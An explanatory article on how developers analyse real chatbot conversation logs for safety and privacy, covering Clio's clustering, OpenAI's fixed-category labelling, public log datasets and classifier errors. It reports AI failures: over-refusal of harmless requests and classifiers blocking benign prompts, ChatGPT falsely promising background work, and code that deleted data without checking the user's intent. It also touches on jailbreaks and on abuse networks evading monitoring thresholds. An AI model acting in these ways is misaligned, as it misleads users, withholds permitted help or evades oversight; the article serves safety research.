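# Studying real user conversations for AI safety while protecting privacy

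## What do chatbot logs contain, and why do developers study them?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so every message a user sends passes through the developer's systems, and the developer usually keeps a copy for a while. This stored record, called a conversation log, contains the user's messages, the model's replies and the account data attached to them. Logs and usage records from a model in public use are also called deployment data, to distinguish them from the test data that a developer produces before release.

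Developers study logs to learn what people do with a model, especially where it does harm or fails to help. But the same logs hold some of the most private things people write. Anyone searching a million conversations for scams will also come across many about diagnoses, divorces and job applications.

### What a log holds, and who can see it

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives a fairly full list of the data OpenAI collects from ChatGPT users. The content includes prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video, and data from other services the user has connected. Account data includes the user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment records. The user's browser or device supplies an internet (IP) address, the date and time of each request, device identifiers and a rough location.

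Chatbot logs can also include the output of safety classifiers, which are automated models that label a message or conversation as breaking, or not breaking, a usage rule. According to the help page *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, keeps both the text of flagged chats and their "trust and safety classification scores."

Developers mostly use software to read chatbot logs. OpenAI's policy allows it to monitor any content on its platforms for misuse, and in practice it relies on automated checks because staff could not review that much content. Human access is more limited. Anthropic says its employees cannot open a user's conversations by default, except when the user agrees to share a chat as part of giving feedback or when designated members of its Trust & Safety team need to read one to enforce the usage rules. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive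 data into my chats with Claude* adds that if users let the company train models on their chats, a small number of training staff can see those chats after the company has unlinked them from the user's ID.

Contractors may see logs too. OpenAI's policy lists "support and safety services" among the vendors that handle personal data on the company's instructions. A proposed class action alleges that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The plaintiffs have not proved this.

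Outside researchers usually get far less access to chatbot logs than a developer's staff do. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three research institutions study their own questions using roughly 250,000 conversations each, but they received only categories and percentages and never saw the conversations.

Courts can order developers to hand over millions of logs. In January 2026, a federal judge in New York upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million ChatGPT logs in a copyright case (Mealey's, *OpenAI Can’t Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). OpenAI had proposed to search the logs and produce only conversations that involved the New York Times and the other plaintiffs. The judge accepted that users' privacy was sufficiently protected by the limit on the number of logs, the removal of identifying details and a protective order (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over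 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Two months later, the magistrate judge in the case told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Courts can also order the disclosure of one person's chats, as a December 2026 ruling did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026).

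### Why testing before release falls short

Before releasing a model, developers test it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make it misbehave. Both are useful, but *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, points out that they "can only test for issues we think to look for". People use the same assistant to debug code, plan a wedding and interpret a dream, and nobody can list in advance everything they will try.

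Some abuse appears only once a model has users. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company's own summary of that work, describes a network of automated accounts that the company found in September 2024. The accounts used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke a rule, and a reviewer who opened one would have seen a routine request about keywords. The abuse was visible only in the pattern across accounts. Testers could hardly have found it before release, when there were no accounts to coordinate.

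Attacks also change after release. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations between members of the public and OpenAI's models and searched them for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model out of its restrictions. Many were exact copies of texts circulating online at the time. One appeared 3,903 times from 211 users, and an automated toxicity check flagged about 62% of the replies to it. Testing before release cannot cover jailbreaks that people post later. Developers can also use logs to check whether a fix worked. In the same collection, the share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to a model update that OpenAI made late that month. They inferred this from the timing, so the evidence is only suggestive.

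Developers who go through logs for safety reasons are mostly after misuse, over-refusal and emerging risks. The examples that follow are invented.

- **Misuse** is use that breaks the provider's rules. A man asks for a text message that looks as if it came from a bank and gets the reader to type in a password.
- **Over-refusal** is the assistant declining a harmless request. A chemistry teacher asks which cleaning products must never be mixed, for a poster in the school laboratory, and the assistant says it cannot help with dangerous substances.
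- An **emerging risk** is a harm, or a use that may lead to one, for which nobody has yet written a rule or a test. A company gives its assistant a memory that lasts between chats, and a few months later landlords are pasting in their tenants' letters and asking which tenant would be least likely to fight an eviction.

Logs are also incomplete because they stop at the last message. As Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, a conversation cannot establish what the user intended or show what they did afterward. The man who wants the fake bank message, for example, may run fraud-awareness training.

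### How software sorts conversations

Users send millions of messages a day to a large provider, so software classifiers have to do the first sorting. A classifier can flag a harmless conversation (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, sometimes flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and sometimes missed sexually explicit text when a user asked for a translation of it. A false positive differs from an over-refusal, because a classifier may flag a chat in which the assistant answered well, and the assistant may refuse a question that no classifier flagged.

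Because harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Suppose one conversation in a thousand breaks a rule, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it will flag 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. More than 90% of its flags will be mistakes, so anyone who reads the flagged conversations will mostly be reading private conversations of people who did nothing wrong.

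It is harder to measure how much a classifier misses, because nobody has a complete list of the harmful conversations. One way to estimate it is to run two classifiers over the same text. Zhao and colleagues did this with OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 6.05% of user messages, and an open-source tool called Detoxify, which flagged 8.12%. Only 3.73% of messages were flagged by both. When the researchers checked by hand the messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic, so each tool was missing many toxic messages. These percentages come from the tools of 2023 and 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones, but the same check can be used on newer tools.

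A classifier detects only what someone has built it to detect, so it is poorly suited to finding emerging risks. Clustering groups similar texts without predefined categories. The software first uses a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, "How do I unclog a sink" and "my drain is blocked" have similar embeddings even though they share no words.

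A procedure called k-means then divides the embeddings into groups, or clusters. The analyst picks the number of clusters, k, and the software places k centre points among the embeddings. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats these two steps until the clusters stop changing.

In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took user prompts from 100,000 English conversations, removed the very short and very long ones, and used embeddings to group the rest into 20 clusters. GPT-4 then summarised the common topic of each cluster from the 100 prompts nearest its centre. Five clusters concerned coding and software, and three contained unsafe topics that nobody had told the software to look for. Two others consisted largely of near-identical prompts from a single template, probably sent in batches by scripts. The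 method groups junk prompts too, and someone still has to judge what each cluster means.

### Aggregate study and enforcement

Developers can use chatbot logs in two quite different ways. In aggregate study, a developer looks for patterns across conversations, such as what share of those about medicines end in a refusal, or whether people have begun to use a new feature for something odd. The result is a number or a description of a group, so nobody needs to know who any of the users are. In enforcement, a developer tries to stop particular users, such as the people behind a spam network. It has to trace the pattern to particular accounts, perhaps read some of their chats, and suspend the accounts. This is impossible if the data can't be linked to the users.

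The same software can serve both aggregate study and safety investigations, with different settings. When Anthropic runs its clustering system Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights) for aggregate study, the system discards any cluster that doesn't meet a minimum number of accounts and conversations, and a model then removes any cluster whose description contains private information. For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues explain, the company deliberately uses neither protection, because a rule that hides small groups would also hide a small ring of abusers. It can also link the results back to individual accounts. Instead, Anthropic lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results, and it does not take automated action against accounts based solely on a cluster.

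So a privacy claim that is true of a company's published research, such as "analysts see only groups," can be false of its safety team. The two activities are also connected. When an aggregate study finds a category of rule-breaking, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its safeguards team as standard practice, and it did so with findings from the outside researchers' pilot in mind.

### Why taking out the name is not enough

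Aggregate study still starts from individual conversations. Companies often describe the data they use for it as de-identified, meaning that the data no longer contain names or other direct identifiers. Data are anonymous only if no person is reasonably likely to be identified from them, which is a much higher standard and has its own legal consequences.

An invented conversation shows how people can remain identifiable after their names are removed. A woman tells a chatbot that her doctor has just diagnosed her with lupus. She is the only vet on a small island, and lambing starts in three weeks, so she needs to be well by then. Her joints still hurt on the drug her doctor prescribed, and she asks how much of a second drug she can safely take on top of it. Software deletes the name she signed with and the email address in her account record. Anyone from the island who read the conversation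 would still know who she is, and would learn her diagnosis and prescription. Her job, her home and the season identify her, and she had to mention them for the question to make sense.

Standard tools would leave all of that in place. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues used software that removes names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web links, and a sentence about the island's only vet contains none of these. Tamkin and colleagues set a stricter test for Clio's output. They treat anything that could identify a small group or a specific organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15, as private.

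Technical metadata can link a user's chats. WildChat's creators replaced each IP address with a hash, a scrambled code that stays the same for the same address, and published it with the user's country and state. They said that tracing a conversation back to an individual was not feasible, but acknowledged that researchers might use the hashes to link one user's conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, later linked conversations this way, but advised caution about its results for individual users. Linking matters because a person's chats may reveal a lot together even if each one reveals little.

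### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Most companies do not publish their logs, so outsiders who want to read real conversations generally turn to two public collections. WildChat came from a free chatbot built on OpenAI's models. Anyone could use it without an account after agreeing twice to have their chats collected and published. The first full release held about 1.04 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later version runs to July 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 models. Zheng and colleagues gathered them between April and August 2023 from a website where visitors could try models and compare them side by side. Each record includes the output of OpenAI's moderation tool for every message.

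Neither collection closely resembles ordinary chatbot traffic. According to their creators, LMSYS-Chat-1M's users were mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, and WildChat's probably came largely from the IT community, with a disproportionate number from Reddit forums where people had shared the link. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions with many adversarial and explicit prompts. WildChat required no registration, which may have drawn people who wanted to write things they would not write under their own account. Sexual content made up 88.5% of the WildChat user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged. The later part of the enlarged WildChat also has huge spikes in daily volume that do not seem to come from conversations at all, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excludes everything from September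 2024 onwards.

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and Claude's traffic. Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in all three, but other uses differed. WildChat contained many requests for image-generator prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations meant to test what a model could or would do.

This mismatch caused problems in Anthropic's 2026 pilot. The outside researchers could not read Claude conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the software's answers with the text. Some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could open the chats.

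## How can software summarise millions of conversations without a person reading them?

In both main designs, a language model reads each conversation and produces a short summary or label, and analysts work only with that output. In open-ended clustering, which Anthropic built Clio to do, the model writes a summary of a sentence or two, and software groups the summaries without predefined categories. In fixed-category labelling, which OpenAI's economists used for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), the model assigns each conversation a label from a list the researchers wrote in advance.

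### How Clio builds its clusters

The island vet from the previous section asked how much of a second drug she could safely add to her lupus prescription. Suppose the assistant gave her a dose without asking what else she takes. She then asked it to write a notice telling farmers that a colleague from the mainland would help with the lambing.

The first step is to choose a sample of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues either picked conversations at random or picked the assistant's replies at random and kept the conversation each reply came from. The second method is more likely to select long conversations, so percentages from the two kinds of sample aren't strictly comparable. Analysts can also narrow the sample with a yes-or-no question about each conversation. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, Anthropic had a model pick out conversations that related even loosely to American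 politics or voting, and clustered only those.

Clio then answers a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about each conversation. Ordinary code answers the simple ones, such as how many turns the conversation had. A model answers the rest, such as which language the user wrote in, what the user wanted, and how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. In the 2024 version, Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, described what the user wanted in at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns.

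The model might summarise the vet's conversation as "The user's overall request is to get dosing advice on adding a second medication to an existing lupus treatment." This leaves out her island, her job and the lambing, as Anthropic intended. It also leaves out her smaller request, the notice to the farmers, because the model was summarising the overall request. The summary doesn't show that the assistant gave a dose without asking about her other medicines. To find that out, an analyst would have had to write a facet about it before the run.

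The software next turns each summary into an embedding, in this case a list of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the embeddings. Because the software embeds the summary and not the conversation, anything the summary left out can't affect the grouping. The number of clusters affects how specific each one is. With a few dozen, the vet's conversation would be grouped with those of everyone who asked about their health, and with many thousands it might fall in a cluster about lupus drugs. Anthropic adjusts the number to the sample size but keeps it secret, because people running a network of fake accounts could use it to work out how much they could do without forming a visible cluster.

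A larger model then names each cluster. It reads 50 summaries picked at random from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the name fits the members and sets them apart from their neighbours. If the vet's cluster holds 400 conversations, mostly about combining medicines for long-term illnesses, the model has a one in eight chance of reading her summary. Whether or not it does, the name would probably be something like "Explain interactions between medicines for chronic conditions", which leaves out her lupus as well.

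A large run produces thousands of clusters, which is too many to browse, so Clio builds a hierarchy on top of them. It works as follows:

1. Software embeds the names and descriptions of the clusters and uses k-means to divide them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters each.
2. A model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, then merges the duplicates across neighbourhoods.
3. The model assigns every cluster to one of the broader categories and renames each category to fit what it now contains.
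4. The process repeats until only a few categories remain at the top.

The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each level up. With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, that factor is the square root of 10/1,000, or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100. The vet's cluster might go under "Answer questions about medication and treatment," which might itself go under "Provide health and wellness guidance."

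Analysts can explore the result as a tree or as a map that places similar clusters close together. They can colour the map by any other facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish or the share in which the assistant refused. The vet's conversation is now one of 400 in a cluster, which the map shows as a single dot. An analyst might notice that the assistant refuses unusually often in this cluster, but in a research run could not open the conversations to find out why.

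### The four privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues count four protections in this process:

1. **Summaries.** The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to omit private details.
2. **Thresholds.** Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Counting accounts matters because one person can easily produce hundreds of similar conversations.
3. **Cluster descriptions.** The model that names and describes each cluster also has instructions to omit private details.
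4. **Audit.** Another model reads the finished descriptions and removes every cluster that still contains private information.

If the vet's summary had wrongly mentioned "the only vet on a small island," the detail would still have to get into the description of a cluster with 400 members and then pass the audit. But the thresholds can also hide safety problems. If only three people had asked about her combination of drugs and their conversations formed a separate cluster, Clio would drop it, even if the assistant had given all three a dangerous answer.

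Clio publishes free text, which makes it hard to apply a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. Tamkin and colleagues instead measured leaks by having a model score text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). They considered text acceptable at a score of 3, which means it narrows a person down to a few thousand people.

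About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% after the summary step. Nearly all the cluster descriptions, which are what analysts see, scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The paper's text says this audit covered 5,000 conversations, although its list of runs has 25,000.

The scores depend on the accuracy of the model that gave them. To test it, the team took real cluster descriptions and added fictional private details to some of them. The model classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly. That is a good result, but the 2% error rate is larger than the 1.5% the team was trying to measure after the summary step, so that figure is rough. The final figure is more convincing because almost nothing scored near the cutoff.

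Claude models run every layer except the thresholds, which are counts. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the models' failures could be correlated, so if one model misses a detail, the next may also miss it. The audit used ordinary traffic and did not include conversations written to defeat the protections.

### How accurate the clusters are

Clio's creators checked the stages separately by hand and then tested the whole process on artificial data.

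| What the team checked | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether summaries matched the conversations | 200 Claude conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful | 96% accurate |
| Whether conversations belonged in their clusters | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | About 3% misplaced |
| Whether Clio recovered known topics | 19,476 synthetic transcripts on 20 ordinary topics | 94% accurate |
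| Whether Clio recovered known harmful topics | 19,488 synthetic transcripts on 18 harmful topics | 84% accurate |

For the synthetic tests, the team listed broad topics, and Claude divided each into narrower ones and wrote conversations about them in 15 languages. Because of this, the team knew the right answer for every transcript. On the ordinary topics, Clio was right more than 92% of the time in every language, including Armenian and Georgian, compared with 5% for random guessing.

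Clio formed its own small clusters in this test, but the team supplied the 20 broad topics and had Clio file the clusters under them. The 94% therefore shows that summarising and clustering usually preserve a conversation's subject, but not that Clio would have produced the 20 topics by itself. When Clio also generated the broad categories, most were sensible, but many of the questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues."

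The 84% matters more for safety work. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid harmful material, which also made the synthetic transcripts worse, and partly to overlap between topics such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. If they are right, Clio may do better on real harmful conversations than on synthetic ones. The manual check supports this, since reviewers judged 98% of the summaries of flagged conversations accurate, against 93% for random ones. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations on several subjects, where the model left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

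The team estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) would cost $48.81. Of this, $45.00 pays for the model to read and summarise the conversations, and less than $4 pays for naming the clusters and building the hierarchy. A person who spent one minute on each conversation would need almost 1,700 hours. The estimate covers a single open-ended question, so a study with ten questions would cost several times as much.

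### Where clusters mislead

All the accuracy figures in the table come from questions about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns readers not to cite these figures for facets that ask the model to judge Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions, which the original paper did not validate. The 1-to-5 concern score comes closest to an exception, because human reviewers rated the same 200 conversations as the model, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean the same order.

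Much of Anthropic's guidance for the outside researchers in its 2026 pilot is about questions that force an answer. If a facet requires the model to say what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model will always find something, however small. Anthropic's example is a facet about the user's attitude to running. Given a chat about book recommendations, the model might conclude that the user dislikes running because people read sitting down. Researchers can avoid this by allowing an answer such as "nothing notable," or by having a separate classifier pick out the relevant conversations first. Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford researchers' results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

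Cluster names also tend to be alarmist. Clio's prompts include the line "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred," and Claude already tends to name a problem when someone asks about harm. It can label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence." The vet's cluster might be named "Provide unsupervised drug dosing instructions," which sounds worse than most of the 400 conversations would look to someone who read them. This tendency is reasonable when Clio is used to find abuse, because missing a cluster is worse than a false alarm, but it is a problem when Clio is used to estimate how common abuse is.

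Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, partly because the model words its summaries differently each time. One topic may split into several clusters because the model described it in several ways, and small, unrelated topics may end up in the same cluster. Anthropic also merges clusters that fall below its thresholds, so some published clusters combine different activities. If a cluster about medicines has 400 conversations one month and 600 the next, that alone is weak evidence that more people are asking about medicines.

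Finally, each conversation goes into only one cluster. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. The vet's conversation is one of them, and anyone using these clusters to count how many people write notices for their customers would miss her.

### Fixed categories at OpenAI

*How People Use ChatGPT* is a working paper by OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming. The researchers analysed about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, a summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the number as 1.5 million.

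Software first removed personal details from the messages. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes a filter of this kind, a model trained to find and mask names, phone numbers and other personal information in training data. Such a filter might well leave in the vet's island and job. That matters less here than it would in Clio, because the next stage produces only labels, which have no room for such details.

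A model then labelled individual messages, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. The researchers chose this compromise because many people keep a single conversation going and change subjects within it, so one label for the whole conversation would mean little, but a message on its own often makes no sense.

The model classified each message by whether it seemed to be part of someone's job, which of 24 topics it was about, and whether the user was asking for information, wanted something done, or was only expressing something. It also matched messages to 332 work activities from O*NET, a database of occupations supported by the US Department of Labor. OpenAI has published the full prompts. The one for topics gives a definition and several examples for each label, and instructs the model to reply with only a label. The prompts about work and about what the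 user wanted also instruct the model not to follow instructions in the conversation, since it might otherwise respond to "write a poem about the sunset" by writing the poem.

How the vet's conversation is classified depends on which of her messages the software samples. Her question about the drugs would probably count as asking, unrelated to work, with the topic "health, fitness, beauty or self-care." Her notice to the farmers would count as doing, related to work, under one of the writing topics. OpenAI's examples for the health topic include "How to do my eyebrows," so the topic does not separate questions about drug doses from questions about grooming. In the published figures, OpenAI then combines the 24 topics into seven, and the health topic joins tutoring and brainstorming under "Practical Guidance." These categories may be detailed enough for an economist, but they leave out nearly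 everything that would interest a safety analyst.

The researchers also wanted to compare how people in different occupations use ChatGPT, which meant linking the labels to information about users' jobs. They used a data clean room, which lets researchers query sensitive data without holding it. An outside company held the data, and the researchers could run only queries approved in advance. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* adds that the clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. Like Clio's thresholds, this rule excluded small groups, so the paper's table of work activities by occupation has blanks wherever too few people fell into a cell.

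OpenAI has since turned this into a regular series called Signals. At launch, OpenAI used the same prompts to label 100,000 messages for each month from July 2024, and added random noise to the published figures for extra privacy. The series now runs to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). It covers only plans that individuals manage themselves and excludes enterprise accounts and OpenAI's coding product Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use.

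### How well the labels match human judgement

OpenAI's researchers could not read the messages in their sample, so they tested their prompts on WildChat and compared the model's labels with those of human readers. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post with the same title as the paper, cites figures from the paper's appendix showing that the test used 149 conversations and that the human readers' agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for the quality of the interaction.

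Kappa corrects for lucky agreement. It is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers choose the same topic for 60% of messages and would do so for 26% by chance, kappa is 0.34/0.74, or about 0.46. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By this measure, human readers agreed moderately about topic and barely at all about quality. When people agree this little, comparing a model's labels with theirs cannot establish that the model is accurate, because the right label is unclear. I would therefore put little weight on findings about quality.

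The test was also too small to show which labels the model handles badly, with 149 conversations across 24 topics, or about six per topic on average. The blog's author tried the prompt about work on an invented conversation that was about work until a casual remark at the end, and the model labelled it as unrelated to work. One invented example is weak evidence, but the prompt's question is about the last message, so similar errors are likely.

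The author suggests that such errors, rather than a change in behaviour, might explain one of the paper's main findings, that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total. This seems unlikely, because errors at a constant rate make a trend look smaller. Suppose the model correctly labels 90% of non-work messages and mislabels 10% of work messages as non-work. If the true share of non-work messages rose from 50% to 75%, the measured share would rise only from 50% to 70%. Errors could create a rise where none existed only if they became more common, for instance because people had started ending more of their work conversations with small talk.

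Anthropic has also used WildChat to check judgements about more than a conversation's topic. For a 2025 study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations, Anthropic labelled some WildChat conversations by hand and revised its definitions and prompts until Claude and the human labellers agreed more than 80% of the time. Unlike kappa, a plain percentage isn't corrected for chance agreement. For example, if something occurs in 3% of conversations, a model that always answers "no" will be right 97% of the time.

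Testing on public conversations spares users' privacy, but the results may not carry over to a company's own traffic, as the researchers in Anthropic's pilot found. OpenAI, however, found that the rates at which its models misbehaved on WildChat prompts were "surprisingly predictive" of the rates in real use. That finding is about how models behave, and a labelling prompt could still fail on kinds of conversation that WildChat lacks. Reading some real conversations is the direct way to check, and Anthropic's reviewers did this with the 200 conversations in the Clio paper.

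### What each design can discover and measure

Clustering is better at finding things nobody thought to look for. If enough of the landlords described earlier pasted in their tenants' letters and asked which tenant would be least likely to fight an eviction, Clio could produce a cluster named something like "Assess which tenants will contest eviction," and an analyst who had never thought of the problem might notice it. Under OpenAI's topics, the same messages would be split among advice, summaries and "other," and the monthly figures would barely change.

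Fixed categories are better for counting. Because the question stays the same from month to month, a change in the answer is easier to interpret. Researchers can also estimate how often the labels are wrong and correct for it, which they can't do with clusters whose boundaries move between runs. Fixed categories can also count something rare if someone has written a question about it, whereas Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is no use for spotting a single case of extreme misuse, and that a behaviour may be present even if no cluster shows it.

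Anthropic now recommends combining the two designs, using classifiers to measure how common something is and clusters to see what each category contains. Clio can already do both, since it counts the answers to multiple-choice facets. An analyst who found the landlords' cluster could write a yes-or-no question about evictions, test it on conversations that people had labelled by hand, and then run it on a new sample every month.

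Other large developers have used similar methods. Tamkin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identified 25 broad categories of use. They also cite TnT-LLM, a text-mining system that groups texts and summarises the groups. OpenAI's researchers followed a study of Microsoft Copilot users when they matched messages to work activities. Google has also published research on how people use its AI, which Deming's *I Read the AI Usage Reports* discusses alongside the studies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google researchers have designed Urania, a clustering system with the formal privacy guarantee that Clio lacks.

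## What do these methods find out about misuse, over-refusal and new risks?

So far, clustering has been most useful for catching people who run many accounts at once. It has been less useful for discovering unexpected kinds of harm, and it is nearly useless for finding very rare ones.

### Coordinated misuse

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which Clio led Anthropic to remove accounts. The spam network from the first section used many accounts to request search-engine keywords on one topic, and any one of those requests could have come from someone in marketing. Another group of accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Each of those chats broke a rule, but Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of this sort, and one chat would have looked like one user testing the limits. Anthropic says it removed these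 accounts because they were coordinated, not because of the content. In the third case, several accounts produced a lot of suspicious traffic, and investigators concluded that their owners were reselling access to Claude. A single chat would reveal little about reselling, since the customer might just want help with an essay.

Clio could connect these accounts because it groups conversations by meaning. Several of the networks used formats that a search for repeated text would have missed. The clusters were only leads, so a few authorised staff read some of the conversations and examined the accounts before Anthropic removed anyone.

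Anthropic chose which examples to publish, so we can't use them to estimate what share of such networks Clio catches. A network that varied its topics as well as its wording might never form a recognisable cluster.

### Looking for unexpected risks

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for risks it might not have foreseen. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a desktop computer. The company had tested this ability before launch but assumed it had missed some risks, so it used a model to pick out conversations in which Claude was operating a computer and ran Clio on a large sample of them. Tamkin and colleagues report that the safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts, but they don't name any harm that the clusters revealed, so it is hard to judge how much Clio added.

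Most clusters from the months before the 2024 US elections were benign, such as explanations of the American political system. Some led to further Clio runs, limited manual review and, in some cases, the removal of accounts. Most of the activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already banned. Its account doesn't mention the new forms of election interference that the team was worried about.

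More recent work at OpenAI looks for failures by the model instead of misuse by the user. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which a model reads past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then considers whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

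The failures varied. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and deliver the result later, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT did not check what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote code that deleted whole rows. A test written in advance could easily miss this second failure, because the code worked as designed and only the user's reaction revealed the mistake.

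As a check, Sheahan clustered the failures by model. The results matched differences that users had already complained about, such as GPT-5 being less warm than GPT-4o, which suggests the method picks up real patterns. But it depends on users getting upset, so it should be much worse at finding failures that people enjoy. For example, a user may be happy throughout a conversation in which a chatbot flatters them into a bad business decision. The method also offers less privacy than Clio, since the model quotes individual conversations as evidence. Sheahan paraphrased, translated and redacted the published examples.

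In Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers, a Stanford team found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, to Claude in more than half of the conversations the team studied. This is a possible risk, though it is neither misuse nor an obvious failure. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. People were most likely to delegate it when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because Claude itself classified which tasks were consequential.

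Some categories in the pilot also revealed misuse. Anthropic shared most of them with the researchers but altered or removed those that described how users had got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study. The figure covers only what Anthropic altered or removed, so it isn't an estimate of how common misuse is.

### Where safety classifiers go wrong

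Clio can also help a developer find mistakes in its other safeguards by showing which clusters of conversations they assess differently from Clio. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of Claude conversations and, for every cluster, compared the average of the model's 1-to-5 concern scores with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but one explained only about half of the variation in the other.

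The classifiers were probably raising false alarms where they flagged many conversations that had low concern scores. This happened with requests for help with résumés and job applications, perhaps because those documents are full of personal details and Anthropic's rules prohibit using Claude to track people. It also happened with security-related programming questions, the Dungeons & Dragons statistics from the first section, and advice on choosing a profile picture.

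In clusters with high concern scores but few flags, the classifiers were probably missing conversations they should have flagged. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster titled "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content" and 31% in one titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes."

The classifiers did not necessarily miss 69% of the violations in the role-play cluster. Cluster titles tend to be exaggerated, and some of those conversations may have broken no rule. The concern score is also a model's estimate, although the team treated it as the correct answer for this comparison. That is reasonable for résumés, where anyone can see which system made the mistake, but less so for dark fiction, where people disagree about what should count as harmful. Even when a classifier did miss a violation, Claude may have refused to help.

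### Refusals of harmless requests

A wrong flag can become an over-refusal when the classifier is able to stop a reply. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three sources of refusals: a classifier that blocks the request, the model's own written refusal, and a filter on the finished answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, a public set of harmless requests that look harmful, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused about 74% of the refusals, and training the model to refuse less would have fixed only the rest.

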